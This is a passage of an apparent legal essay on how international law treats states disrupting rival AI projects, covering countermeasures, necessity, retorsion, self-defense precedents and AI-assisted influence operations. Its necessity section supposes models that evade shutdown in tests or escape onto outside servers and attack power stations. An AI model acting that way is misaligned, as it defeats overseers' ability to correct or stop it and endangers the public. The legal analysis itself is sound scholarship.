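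Giving notice is more awkward for a cyber operation, because the target could move its work or repair its defenses. The commission's articles allow "urgent countermeasures" without prior notice where a state needs them to preserve its rights, for example by freezing assets before the wrongdoer withdraws them. Britain goes further. In the 2018 speech that rejected a sovereignty rule, Jeremy Wright said that a state answering a covert cyber intrusion does not always have to give notice, since doing so could expose sensitive capabilities. That exception is reasonable for an intrusion in progress, but it is harder to apply to distillation, which American officials have complained about publicly for months.

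### Would disabling the servers be proportionate?

A countermeasure must be commensurate with the injury, taking into account the gravity of the wrong and the rights at stake, but it need not cause an equal financial loss. In a dispute over air services that went to arbitration in 1978, France had stopped an American airline from changing to a smaller aircraft in London on its way to Paris, and the United States responded by suspending all Air France flights to Los Angeles. The tribunal accepted the harsher response, partly because the dispute involved an important principle of American aviation policy. Both measures also concerned the same field and the same routes.

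The Danube diversion failed this test. Czechoslovakia had taken control of a river that Hungary had a right to share, and the court looked at the nature of that right as well as the size of the loss.

According to CISA, the injury from distillation is that Chinese companies save development time and money and may close the gap with American ones. If distillation were an international wrong, briefly disabling the system that sends the queries might be a proportionate response. Disabling all of a company's training servers for a month is less likely to be proportionate, since much of the work on them may have nothing to do with distillation. Alibaba runs a large cloud business, and an operation that cut off service to its other customers would be very hard to defend. Countermeasures must not affect obligations to protect fundamental human rights, so it matters whether a hospital is among those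 customers.

The effects must also be reversible as far as possible. A state with several lawful and effective options should choose one that lets it restore the earlier position. Temporarily stopping servers could meet this condition, but erasing a model's weights probably would not if the developer had no other copy. The commentary warns that irreparable damage could amount to punishment. Erasing the weights also might not undo the injury, since anyone can download many Chinese models.

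Private ownership does not rule out a countermeasure. If a state lawfully suspends a trade agreement, companies may go bankrupt, and the law allows such side effects on their interests. But a countermeasure against one state doesn't excuse a breach of anyone else's rights. One tribunal held that foreign investors had their own rights under the North American trade agreement, and that Mexico could not override them to put pressure on the United States. Likewise, if a Chinese company's servers are in Malaysia, a valid countermeasure against China would not excuse a breach of Malaysia's rights.

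### Acting on another state's behalf

Suppose saboteurs working for a foreign government corrupt the diagnostic model that a small country's health service relies on. The country has a strong legal complaint but no cyber unit. May a powerful ally take countermeasures on its behalf?

Article 54 of the commission's 2001 articles preserves the right of states other than the injured one to take "lawful measures" when a breach concerns a group of states or the international community, but deliberately doesn't say whether these include countermeasures. The practice that the commission reviewed was mostly economic. After Argentina seized the Falkland Islands in 1982, European states, Australia, Canada and New Zealand restricted trade with it at Britain's request. In 1998 several European governments banned Yugoslav flights over the crisis in Kosovo, although some had aviation treaties that required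 notice. Britain defended its ban on "moral and political grounds", which is weak evidence that it thought it had a legal right. The commission found that the practice was sparse and that there was no clearly recognized right for such states to take countermeasures.

Governments disagree about whether a state may use countermeasures to support another state that has been directly injured. Estonia's president said in 2019 that it may. France denied this in the same year, and Canada said in 2022 that there was too little practice to support it. The case for allowing such help is that small states can't use their right to countermeasures without it. But a great power that wanted to disrupt a rival's AI industry could usually find an injured ally and claim to be helping it. Requiring a genuine request from the victim and limiting the response to the victim's own injury would reduce that danger.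 It is still uncertain whether the law permits these countermeasures, but an ally can avoid the problem by repairing the victim's systems or strengthening its defenses, which needs no legal excuse.

### Necessity and the fear of losing control

A government that fears an accident could plead necessity, because the plea doesn't depend on a wrongful act attributable to the other state. Under Article 25, the action must be the only way to safeguard an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril. It must not seriously impair an essential interest of the states whose rights it infringes or of the international community. A state that contributed to the situation can't plead necessity. The plea also can't excuse a breach of a peremptory norm, which is a rule that states can't set aside even by treaty. Lawyers generally consider the prohibition of aggression to be such a norm.

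A standard example of necessity is the tanker *Torrey Canyon*, which ran aground outside British waters in 1967 and began to spill oil towards the coast. After other methods failed, Britain bombed the ship to burn the remaining oil, and no state protested. The danger was visible, and Britain had a physical target in the wreck.

Hungary faced a much less certain danger. The court accepted that protecting the environment could be an essential interest, but found that the feared damage was not sufficiently established in 1989 and that Hungary had other ways to deal with it. A distant peril can count as imminent, but only if it is already clear that it will happen.

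The requirement that the peril be imminent is a serious obstacle for a government worried that a rival will lose control of its AI, so that its developers could no longer correct or stop a system acting against their wishes. If the system might kill large numbers of people in other countries, the interest is essential and the peril is grave. But suppose analysts think that a training run planned for next autumn has a one in ten chance of producing an uncontrollable model. Whatever the moral case for acting, a plea of necessity would almost certainly fail, because by the analysts' own estimate the disaster probably won't happen.

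Now suppose that the model exists, has spread to outside servers and is disabling power stations, and that the rival's government can't or won't stop it. A neighbor that shuts down those servers has a plausible plea of necessity, even though it violates the sovereignty of the states that host them. It would still have to show that a warning or an offer of help would not have been enough, and that the shutdown had a real prospect of working. If copies were running in many other places, disabling one data center might not protect anything. Even if the plea succeeded, the neighbor might still owe compensation for the damage, as Hungary conceded about its own plea.

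Between these cases, the evidence might be good but incomplete, such as tests in which the model repeatedly evades shutdown. A court would probably want more. The danger from an uncontrolled AI could become certain only when it was too late to act, and the test arguably suits disputes over rivers better than disputes over software. These are good reasons to change the law, but they are less convincing as an account of the present law, since the commission framed necessity as an exceptional plea precisely because states could easily abuse it.

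A state that is racing to build the same technology would also find it harder to plead necessity. In early 1989 Hungary agreed to speed up the Danube project, but it suspended the work only months later. The court held that Hungary had helped to bring about the situation it complained of. A government that poured money into frontier AI, urged its companies to win the race and then sabotaged a competitor for going too fast would be open to the same objection.

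A government pleading necessity could reply that the rival chose its own safety measures. That reply has some force, because the International Law Commission bars the plea only if the state's contribution to the situation was substantial, and merely having an AI industry probably doesn't meet that test. But a leading developer may have set a pace that led its rival to neglect safety, and both the United States and China would find it hard to prove they hadn't. A racing state would strengthen its case by pausing its own comparable work and offering the rival a mutual halt before resorting to disruption. A country with no frontier project would have a stronger plea on this point, though it would often be less able to carry out the disruption.

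### Retorsion, which needs no excuse

Retorsion is an unfriendly act that breaks no international obligation, such as expelling a diplomat, withdrawing voluntary aid or imposing an embargo that no treaty forbids. A state can use it against a country that has done nothing unlawful, and it doesn't have to give notice or prove attribution.

American chip controls are the main example in AI. On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department announced a rule meant to stop companies based in countries such as China from training advanced models on American chips in foreign data centers. The rule also requires new licenses for sales of advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). These five countries may resent the licensing requirement, but the United States has no general duty to sell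 them chips.

These lawful measures may delay a rival more than a short act of sabotage would. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites anonymous sources who said that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. The newspaper's sources also said that Z.AI's next flagship model was late, partly because American companies had become better at blocking distillation. The forecasts could be wrong, but if lawful measures can cause delays this long, a government will struggle to argue that sabotage was the only way to protect itself.

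The United States has also left some of its options unused. By June 2026 an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to a trade blacklist, but the administration held back to avoid friction with China, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). As of October the administration had not blacklisted any Chinese open-weight developer over distillation (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*).

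Calling a measure retorsion doesn't make it lawful. China challenged earlier American chip controls at the WTO in 2022, and the United States relies on an exception for national security. If the controls broke trade rules and the exception did not apply, they would need another legal justification. Retorsion also depends on having something to withhold. Chip controls give the United States leverage because other countries want to buy the chips, and a state with no comparable product has much less leverage. Neither chip controls nor a blacklist can remove a model from the computers of people who have already downloaded it.

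## When disruption becomes a use of force, and whether self-defense can justify it

Countermeasures cannot lawfully involve force, so a government planning to disrupt a rival's AI project needs to know which operations count as force. An operation that falls short of force may still draw a complaint that it violates sovereignty or the rule against intervention. If the operation does amount to force, Article 2(4) of the UN Charter prohibits it unless the state where it takes place consents, the Security Council authorizes it, or the government is acting in self-defense. Governments that fear a rival's technology usually claim self-defense, but that claim is hard to support when the project hasn't harmed anyone yet.

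### The scale-and-effects test

Bombing a data center is plainly a use of force. For remote operations, governments largely ignore the method and usually ask whether the scale and effects are comparable to those of a conventional operation that would count as force. The phrase "scale and effects" comes from the International Court of Justice's *Nicaragua* judgment, which used it to identify armed attacks. The Tallinn Manual's experts later applied it to uses of force generally. Schmitt and Pakkam (2024), in *Cyberspace and the Jus ad Bellum* (the law on resorting to force), found no state that objected to this test. Their survey covers 39 states, NATO and the African Union, according to Pakkam's summary in the Lieber Institute's *The Evolving Interpretation of the Use of Force in Cyber Operations* (2024).

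Governments agree that operations that kill or injure people or cause extensive physical damage are uses of force. Israel gives the example of hacking a railroad to make trains collide, and Poland cites permanent and significant damage to a power plant. A remote operation that set fire to a training cluster would fall in this category.

When a cyber operation causes no physical damage, lawyers use a list of factors to judge whether it was a use of force. Schmitt proposed the first six in 1999 and recounts their history in the Lieber Institute's *The Evolution of Cyber Jus ad Bellum Thresholds*: how severe the effects are, how soon they appear, how directly they follow from the operation, how deeply it intrudes, whether the effects are measurable, and whether the law presumes that kind of conduct to be legitimate. The Tallinn experts added others, such as military involvement, the nature of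 the target and the attacker's record. Only severity can settle the matter by itself, so an operation that penetrated a developer's most closely guarded training system but set its work back by only an afternoon would probably not be a use of force.

The experts thought force could include operations that cause no direct damage, because the *Nicaragua* judgment had treated arming and training guerrillas as a use of force. That inference is reasonable, but there is no agreement on how much weight each factor should have. Schmitt and Pakkam note that governments pick the factors they like and sometimes add their own. The list of factors is more useful for predicting how governments will react to an operation than for proving that it was unlawful.

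### Lost function, lost money and lost data

France does not rule out that an operation without physical effects could be a use of force. Norway says that severe disruption, such as digital sabotage of a power grid or telecommunications network, could qualify. Both are concerned with services that a society relies on. A half-trained model provides no service yet, so stopping a training run for a month would probably not be a use of force under either view. Disabling a hosted model that dispatches ambulances across half a country would come much closer to being one.

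Governments have traditionally not regarded economic pressure as force, even when sanctions do great damage. But the Netherlands and Denmark say they cannot rule out that a cyber operation with very serious economic effects would qualify as force, and Norway says that one causing widespread economic destabilization may. Sabotage that ruined a large AI company could cause greater losses than many bombings do, but it wouldn't necessarily cause a national economic crisis.

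It is harder to say whether destroying data is a use of force. Suppose an intruder deletes the only copy of a model's weights. The developer has lost something that may have cost billions of dollars to make, but every machine still works. NATO's cyber doctrine includes the reversibility of effects among its criteria, which would help the developer's government argue that the deletion was a use of force. A bomb that did equally expensive damage would certainly be one, but it is disputed whether losing data is equivalent to losing property. Most governments would probably judge the deletion by the consequences of losing the data, and if it only delayed a product by a year, few would call it force.

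### Stuxnet

The closest precedent for sabotaging a rival's strategic technology is Stuxnet, malicious software discovered in 2010 that damaged centrifuges used to enrich uranium at Iran's Natanz plant. *Was Stuxnet an Act of War?* (Fidler, 2011) puts the reported damage at about 1,000 centrifuges. *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran*, a New York Times article reproduced by the International Committee of the Red Cross, reports that the last in a series of attacks temporarily disabled nearly 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges then running. The article attributes the operation to the United States and Israel.

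Schmitt told The Washington Times (2013) that the experts behind the first Tallinn Manual agreed unanimously that Stuxnet was an act of force, but they disagreed about whether it was severe enough to be an armed attack. *Cyber Operations as Nuclear Counterproliferation Measures* (Roscini, 2014) concludes that Stuxnet was a use of force if it damaged the centrifuges, though arguably not an armed attack. The damage was open to some doubt. International inspectors reported that Iran had stopped feeding uranium into many centrifuges, but faulty equipment could also have been the cause.

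Governments said much less about Stuxnet than lawyers did. Fidler noted in 2011 that no state, not even Iran, had called it an illegal use of force, and he took this silence as a sign that states did not think the rules on force applied. On this account, the major cyber powers wanted a higher threshold for cyber operations so that they could carry out more of these operations.

Roscini's reply is more convincing. In 2012 Iran's foreign minister told the Security Council that cyberattacks on the country's nuclear facilities were "nuclear terrorism" and a grave violation of the UN Charter's principles. Members of Iran's UN mission later referred to Article 2(4) in a newspaper article, so Corn and Jensen overstate slightly when they write that no state has claimed Stuxnet was a use of force. Other governments' silence proves little because no state had admitted to the operation or offered a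 legal justification for them to accept or reject. Those governments may also have lacked reliable facts, welcomed the delay to Iran's program, or wanted to keep the same option for themselves.

By analogy, a remote operation that ruined several thousand AI chips would probably be a use of force even if nobody was hurt. If the operation only switched the chips off, the answer would depend on the contested standards for when loss of function counts as a use of force.

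### From use of force to armed attack

A state that suffers a use of force may still have no right to use force in return, because self-defense requires an armed attack and only the gravest uses of force count as one. The *Nicaragua* judgment drew that distinction, and most governments that have addressed it for cyber operations accept it. If the use of force falls below that threshold, the victim is left with retorsion and countermeasures.

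The United States disagrees. According to CCDCOE's *National position of the United States of America (2012)*, it holds that self-defense potentially applies against any illegal use of force, and that a use of deadly force need not meet any further threshold to count as an armed attack. Schmitt and Pakkam found no other state that had publicly taken this view of cyber operations, and they call it an outlier.

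The American view is awkward for an American government considering sabotage. If the United States remotely wrecked a Chinese training cluster, most governments would ask whether the damage was grave enough to allow China to respond with force. Under the American view, China wouldn't have to show that the damage was that grave, only that its response was necessary and proportionate, and China could cite this view without sharing it. Its response could include missiles, since governments generally accept that a state may answer a cyber armed attack with conventional weapons.

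An operation that causes an outage without destruction is the hardest to classify as an armed attack. CCDCOE's *Cyber operation against the power grid* treats the absence of destructive effects as strong evidence that an operation is not an armed attack, though some Tallinn Manual experts would count one that severely affects critical infrastructure. Singapore thinks a sustained, long-term outage of such infrastructure might qualify, and France would also count operations that cause considerable economic damage. France, Singapore and NATO accept that related cyberattacks can together amount to an armed attack even if none would alone, so a government that damaged one of a rival's computing clusters every few months could not assume that each incident would be judged separately.

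### Necessity, proportionality and imminence

Force in self-defense must be necessary, meaning that nothing short of force would prevent or stop the armed attack. It must also be proportionate, so the defender may use only as much force as the situation requires. If a remote shutdown would stop an attack run from a data center, the defender may not destroy the building.

Although Article 51 refers to an attack that occurs, most governments accept that a state doesn't have to wait until it has been attacked. The traditional standard for acting first dates from 1837, when British forces crossed into the United States and burned the *Caroline*, a steamboat that was supplying Canadian rebels. The American secretary of state, Daniel Webster, later wrote that the need for self-defense must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". By this standard,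 an attack is imminent only if it is about to happen.

Scholars developed a looser standard after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Under this "last window of opportunity" standard, which most of the Tallinn experts accepted, a state may act once the attacker is clearly committed to an armed attack and the state would lose its chance to defend itself effectively by waiting. Australia defends this standard by arguing that a cyberattack could kill many people and might begin in a split second. The United States has supported it outside the cyber context. The Lieber Institute's *Assessing the Legality of Israel’s Action Against Iran Under International Law* explains that the standard appeals most in cases of terrorism and weapons of mass destruction, where waiting could be catastrophic.

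The looser standard changes how long a state must wait, but it still requires that the attacker has committed itself to attacking. Acting against such an attacker is anticipatory self-defense, while acting against a rival that might later decide to attack is preventive. France says that international law doesn't allow preventive action, and Brazil and Germany have given similar warnings. The African Union calls even anticipatory self-defense controversial, although Schmitt and Pakkam could not tell whether its doubts extend beyond cyberspace.

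### Osirak, Syria and Iran

Strikes on nuclear sites are the best available evidence of how governments might treat a strike on an AI project, because those strikes were also meant to stop a rival from acquiring a dangerous capability.

On June 7, 1981, Israel bombed Osirak, an Iraqi reactor that it believed would produce material for nuclear weapons. Twelve days later, the Security Council condemned the attack as a "clear violation" of the UN Charter in *Resolution 487*. All fifteen members, including the United States, voted for the resolution, according to the Council's voting record.

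Israel's 2007 strike on a suspected reactor in Syria caused far less diplomatic trouble. Israel did not publicly acknowledge it until 2018, Syria denied that the building was a reactor, and the Security Council adopted no resolution. Roscini's point about Stuxnet applies here too. For a decade Israel made no official legal claim for other governments to accept or reject, so their milder reaction does not show that they had become more tolerant since 1981.

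Israel began striking Iran's nuclear program on June 13, 2025, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on June 22. Both later claimed self-defense in letters to the Security Council. *Jus ad Bellum Under Strain* (Opinio Juris, 2025) summarizes their claims as anticipatory self-defense and the collective defense of an ally. According to the Israel Democracy Institute's *A New War or a New Stage in an Ongoing War*, the United Arab Emirates, Egypt and Saudi Arabia condemned Israel's operation, while the United States, France and Germany reaffirmed Israel's right to defend itself. But after the American strikes, Britain and France stressed that they had not taken part and called for diplomacy, the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation reports. Russia, China and Pakistan proposed a resolution condemning the attacks on nuclear sites, but their draft did not name Israel or the United States, according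 to RTÉ (2025). The Council adopted nothing comparable to Resolution 487.

Israel argued that it had little time to act because Iran was preparing to test the assembly of a nuclear weapon, and that Iran was also planning another attack on several fronts. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law defended the strike as the last feasible opportunity to act, since Israel could hardly defend itself against a finished weapon, and pointed out that the two countries were already in an armed conflict. International lawyers who signed a petition on Völkerrechtsblog answered that "preventive self-defense" had no legal basis. Much of this dispute is about facts. Federica D'Alessandra, in the International Bar Association's *Airstrikes on Iran*, says that a defense based on the last opportunity to act depends on whether Iran was actively assembling a weapon at the time. Another lawyer in the same article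 says it was well known that the site the Americans hit would contain no weapons for months or years.

Governments were still divided when Israel and the United States attacked Iran again on February 28, 2026. The American delegate told the Security Council that Iran must "never ever" be able to threaten the world with a nuclear weapon, according to the UN's *Iran Strikes Could Trigger Wider Conflict in Middle East*. That aim is preventive, although the delegate also accused Iran of trying to assassinate President Trump. The UN's *Bombing of Iran and retaliatory strikes ‘a grave threat’* reports that Russia called the strikes unprovoked aggression, while France urged Iran to respect its international obligations.

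Diplomatic backlash against such strikes seems to have weakened since 1981, at least for a state that has a veto or an ally with one. It is much less clear that the law has changed. In 2025, Israel argued that it expected an attack and was running out of time to prevent it, rather than claiming a general right to stop rivals from becoming dangerous. Arguing for an exception in this way still accepts the rule. The dispute over Iran also arose under a treaty in which Iran had promised not to build nuclear weapons, and no comparable treaty restricts the training of AI models.

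### Could a training run be an imminent armed attack?

In the earlier example, a government's analysts expect a rival's new training cluster to produce a model good enough to break into its power grid. Some supporters of the MAIM deterrence scheme would let that government act before the model was finished. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* argues that seeking dominance through superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, "can be considered an act of war", and that threatening sabotage can be a proportionate response. The article responds to Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research organization RAND, who had called such threats "unilateral and coercive".

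International law doesn't use the concept of an act of war, as Fidler points out, so a government would have to translate this into a claim about an armed attack. The best version would go something like this:

1. The rival's leaders have decided to use the model, once it is ready, to disable other countries' power grids or nuclear forces.
2. The model will be able to do this, and the damage will be grave enough to be an armed attack.
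3. The attack will come too fast for anyone to stop it after training ends, so the training run is the last opportunity.
4. No measure short of force will stop the run.

If all four claims are true, the last-window standard seems to be met. Australia's split-second argument applies well to a finished model that could attack thousands of systems at once. The government could add that a training run can be stopped at one site, whereas copies of a finished model might soon be running in many places.

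The first claim is the hardest to establish, because a state can want dominance without having decided to attack. It might use a much better model to intimidate its neighbors, and a threat of force would violate the Charter, but it would not be an armed attack. Roscini argues that even acquiring nuclear weapons in breach of a treaty isn't an armed attack unless the state uses them or is about to. The case for treating a training run as an armed attack is weaker still, because the same model might write software, tutor children and help to plan a war, and its developer may not know in advance how good it will be at any of these.

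The second and third claims are therefore forecasts. The model may be less capable than expected, and the government's own defenses may improve in the meantime, perhaps with help from AI. The fourth is difficult to prove while the government can still try export controls, negotiations or better network security. Also, if a bid for superintelligence counted as an imminent armed attack, the United States and China might each have a legal right to bomb the other's data centers. MAIM's supporters can reply that they object only to a bid for exclusive dominance, but a rival looking at a large cluster from outside can't easily tell whether that is the goal, and each government is likely to assume the worst about the other's project.

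Under current law, a training run by itself almost certainly doesn't justify the use of force in self-defense. Some arguments to the contrary are proposals for new law. AI Frontiers writes that norms *should* become more accepting of efforts to disrupt such projects. Lubin (2025), in *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum*, argues that the Charter does too little to regulate peacetime military preparations with disruptive technologies. If Lubin is right, that is a good reason to negotiate new rules, but it also suggests that current law doesn't treat dangerous preparation as an attack.

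The answer could change with better evidence. Satellite pictures of the cluster and a forecast of the model's abilities would show neither a present capability nor an intention to attack. If an earlier model from the same developer had disabled grid equipment in tests, and the rival's army had set up a unit to use its successor, that would be good evidence of capability and military purpose. It still would not show a commitment to attack, since armies routinely prepare for wars their governments have not decided to fight.

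Now suppose the government obtains an authentic order for an attack on its power grid as soon as training finishes in six weeks. Under Webster's standard it would probably still have to wait, because six weeks leaves time to deliberate and try other means. Under the last-window standard it might lawfully disable the cluster, if it could also show that the attack would cause grave harm, that it could not defend itself later, and that warnings and demands had failed. The choice between the two standards matters most in this case. Even here, the justification comes from the planned attack, and the cluster is a target only because disabling it can stop that attack.

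The rival could weaken the case against it by letting outsiders test the model, showing that its customers are mostly civilian, or accepting limits on military use. But it would not have to prove its innocence, because the state claiming self-defense has the burden of proof.

If the government instead fears that the rival will lose control of the model, self-defense is the wrong argument, because losing control by accident isn't an armed attack by the rival. The government would have to plead necessity, and it is doubtful that necessity can excuse force at all.

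States disagree about whether they may use force in self-defense against a private developer acting without state direction. The United States, Germany and Denmark accept self-defense against armed attacks by non-state groups, but Brazil and the African Union require an attack attributable to a state. If the developer's servers were in Malaysia, and Malaysia was unwilling or unable to stop an actual or imminent attack, the United States would also claim a right to act there without Malaysia's consent. France and Brazil reject that doctrine.

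### Consent and the Security Council

A government acting with the host state's consent doesn't have to show that an attack is imminent, even if it destroys the site. The consent would have to come from the state, since the company that owns the building can't give it. But a host government willing to allow an attack could usually close the site under its own laws instead. Neither option helps if the rival builds the cluster on its own territory.

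The Security Council can authorize force if it finds a threat to the peace, even if nobody has broken international law. In 2004 it described the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons as such a threat, and it could say the same about a particular AI project. Roscini argues that the Council's power to authorize military action extends to cyberattacks that amount to force. Sanctions alone would not authorize an attack. When the Council restricted trade and froze assets over Iran's nuclear program, several governments said during the debates that the resolutions did not allow force. Permanent members can veto resolutions to protect allies, so authorization is realistic only for a project in a country that none of them wants to shield.

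## Disrupting AI propaganda and other content operations

AI-written posts that flood a country before an election don't usually injure anyone or break anything, so the government there could hardly claim self-defense against them. It may not need to, because the models, accounts and websites behind the posts often belong to companies that will cooperate or that answer to a friendly court. The legal difficulties start when the government wants to act against the operators themselves in a country that protects them.

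### Two operations that used ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on October 8, 2026, describes a Russian and an Iranian operation whose ChatGPT accounts the company had closed. The operators of both hid behind invented people or organizations.

Russian operators ran a research platform in Latin America called the Social Research Center, whose supposed leader, Mia Clark, did not exist. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the center recruited local researchers, who wrote much of what it published and apparently knew nothing of the Russian connection. The operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors, but also to forge leaked documents and script fake audio recordings. In one fake clip, a supposed employee of Bolivia's state water company warned that the government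 was about to cut off water to La Paz. The government had to deny it, according to *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026).

The operators claimed to have impersonated a regional education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement killed Poles and Jews in the Second World War. A Peruvian outlet reported that one such event took place. After a Polish report about it, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning Bandera's supporters from entering the country, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

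The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish their articles about the US-Iran war and pitch them to editors. OpenAI found almost 100 of these articles in roughly a dozen small and midsize outlets, one of which had nearly 2 million Facebook followers. The operators also produced batches of social media comments, which attracted few likes or replies. OpenAI thought the operators were probably a firm working for hire, but could not identify it.

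OpenAI rates impact from 1 to 6 on the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo published through Brookings in 2020 before joining the company. The company gave the Russian operation a 5, the Iranian articles a 4 and the Iranian comments a 2. A 5 is unusual, since none of the first five operations that OpenAI reported scored above 2, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024). But the scale measures how far a story travels, not how many people it persuades, and the Russian score depends heavily on one politician's reaction. The operators also claimed credit in their reports for events they had nothing to do with.

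By October 2026 OpenAI had exposed 30 covert influence operations in two and a half years. Those that got material into real media outlets tended to reach further than those that relied on fake accounts, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The most successful parts of the Russian and Iranian operations were a staff of unwitting researchers and a dozen willing editors, and a government could not have removed either by attacking a server. OpenAI concluded that both operations closely resembled those from before AI, though AI made some of the work easier. Darren Linvill, who studies such campaigns at Clemson University, gives AI more credit in the Iranian case. He told NPR that it helped the operators write well enough for legitimate outlets to publish them, which they would have struggled to do a few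 years ago.

### Closing accounts, seizing domains and cutting a connection

OpenAI needed no legal authority beyond its own terms of use to close the accounts. It doesn't offer its models in Russia, and the operators had used VPNs, which disguise a user's location. The rules on sovereignty and intervention bind states, and even if they applied to companies, closing an account on a company's own service wouldn't intrude on any state's territory.

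Closing accounts is quick and does little collateral harm, but operators can go elsewhere. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that operators may use different AI models at different points in their work, and they can also download an open-weight model and run it themselves. OpenAI can't remove what they have already published. When NPR reported on the Iranian operation, one invented journalist's posts were still in the community section of Daily Kos, an American news site. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports that about six weeks earlier the company had banned another group of Russian accounts, which promoted a supposed "expert community" based in Israel.

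A government can go further on its own territory if a court allows it. In July 2024 the US Justice Department announced that it had seized two internet domains and searched 968 accounts on X belonging to a Russian bot network. The network's operators had used AI software called Meliorator to help create fake personas, many of them supposedly American. The department said that an employee of the Russian state broadcaster RT had organized the software's development, and that an officer of Russia's security service ran the network with the Kremlin's approval and money. The operators bought the two domains from an American provider and used them to create the email addresses they needed to register accounts. The department said this broke American sanctions and money-laundering law, a claim that didn't require it to prove that any of the posts were false.

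X suspended the remaining accounts. The network lost its existing personas and its means of making new ones, but the software and the people who ran it were still in Russia. An older Iranian case suggests that, over time, seizures and account removals can leave an operation running with almost no audience. The FBI had seized the domains of IUVM, a propaganda outlet, and social media companies had repeatedly removed its accounts. By 2024 it still had a website and accounts on three networks, with 10, 76 and 274 followers, according to Atlas News' *Threat intelligence report shows ChatGPT use in influence operations* (2024).

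Neither response works against an operator who uses only domestic services. In February 2019 The Washington Post reported that US Cyber Command had cut off internet access for the Internet Research Agency, a company in St. Petersburg that had run fake American accounts during the 2016 election. The outage reportedly began on the day of the 2018 midterm elections and continued for about a day afterward. President Trump confirmed in 2020 that he had authorized the operation.

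American officials were pleased with the result, but a Russian news site linked to the agency said that the attack had damaged some equipment and failed. In 2020 another Russian operation linked to the agency was posing as an independent news outlet, so the outage did not stop its backers for good. Still, an outage of even a day or two may be useful during voting, when nobody has time to correct a new false story.

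The United States never published a detailed justification for the operation under international law. On the British view it may not have needed one, because keeping a company offline for a day or two hardly coerces Russia. On the French view the operation breached Russia's sovereignty. The United States could have called the operation a countermeasure against Russia's election interference, but then it would have had to show that the agency's conduct was attributable to Russia. That would have been awkward because the government's own indictment of the agency, as a federal judge pointed out in 2019, did not link the defendants to the Russian government.

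A government that can get what it needs from a company or a court should do so before using the military. Military action makes most sense when neither can reach the operators and the harm is imminent.

### When propaganda itself breaks the law

States have broadcast propaganda to one another's citizens for about a century, and no general rule forbids it. A foreign government that openly buys advertisements urging voters to reject a trade agreement is trying to change a decision that belongs to another country, but it isn't coercing anyone. Exaggeration and even lies don't automatically make such a campaign unlawful.

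Covert election interference is more contested. Michael Schmitt argued in 2018 that the Internet Research Agency's false identities mattered legally, because American voters could not fairly judge what they were reading without knowing who had written it. On this view, the deception takes away part of the electorate's free choice. The argument explains well what is wrong with using false identities, but it stretches the idea of coercion. A voter who is deceived by one can still vote either way, and domestic campaigns mislead voters too. The case for calling an operation coercive is much stronger when it stops people from voting, for example by giving them the wrong date.

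A few governments have tried to define when persuasion becomes unlawful intervention. Germany's 2021 position is that a state may be intervening unlawfully if it uses disinformation to incite riots or civil strife that seriously impede an election. New Zealand's 2020 statement gives the example of a prolonged disinformation campaign that significantly undermines another state's response to a pandemic. Both judge a campaign by its effects on the country, which must be serious.

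By these standards, most of what OpenAI described in October was probably lawful, though dishonest. The Iranian articles were opinion pieces with false bylines. The Bolivian water recording is closer to unlawful, because the operators released it during anti-government protests and it could have caused panic. Peru may also have a complaint that doesn't depend on coercion. The operators gave schools instructions in the name of a public authority, which might violate sovereignty by interfering with an inherently governmental function, but whether planning school events is such a function is debatable. In any case, OpenAI did not attribute the operation to a Russian agency. It saw signs of a connection to Politology, a reported successor to the influence operations of the late oligarch Yevgeny Prigozhin, who had also funded the Internet Research Agency.

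Incitement to violence is the clearest case. The Genocide Convention makes direct and public incitement to genocide a crime, and the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights requires its parties to prohibit war propaganda and incitement to national, racial or religious hatred. The United States joined the covenant with a reservation protecting free speech. In 1994 a Rwandan radio station, RTLM, encouraged the killing of Tutsi and broadcast the names of people to hunt down. A UN tribunal later convicted two of the station's founders, though an appeals chamber overturned some of the findings.

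American officials considered jamming the radio station RTLM during the Rwandan genocide. A Pentagon memorandum of May 1994 advised against it, calling jamming ineffective and expensive and raising legal objections. Those legal objections look very weak today. A state that jammed RTLM could have made a stronger plea of necessity than almost any government worried about AI is likely to have, because the killing was already under way and the broadcasts were helping to direct it. If an AI system were now producing the same kind of material, tailored to each town, the same reasoning would justify disabling it remotely.

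If a state is responsible for unlawful propaganda short of that, the victim may take proportionate countermeasures. Blocking the accounts through which a foreign agency tells voters the wrong election date might qualify, but taking down a commercial data center because the agency rents a few of its machines almost certainly wouldn't.

### Free expression and reciprocity

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects a right to receive information "regardless of frontiers". A government may restrict that right only by law and only when necessary for purposes such as national security or public order. The audience therefore has an interest in receiving foreign propaganda, even if the propagandist deserves no sympathy. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the US Supreme Court struck down a law that required the post office to hold foreign communist propaganda until the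 addressee asked for it in writing.

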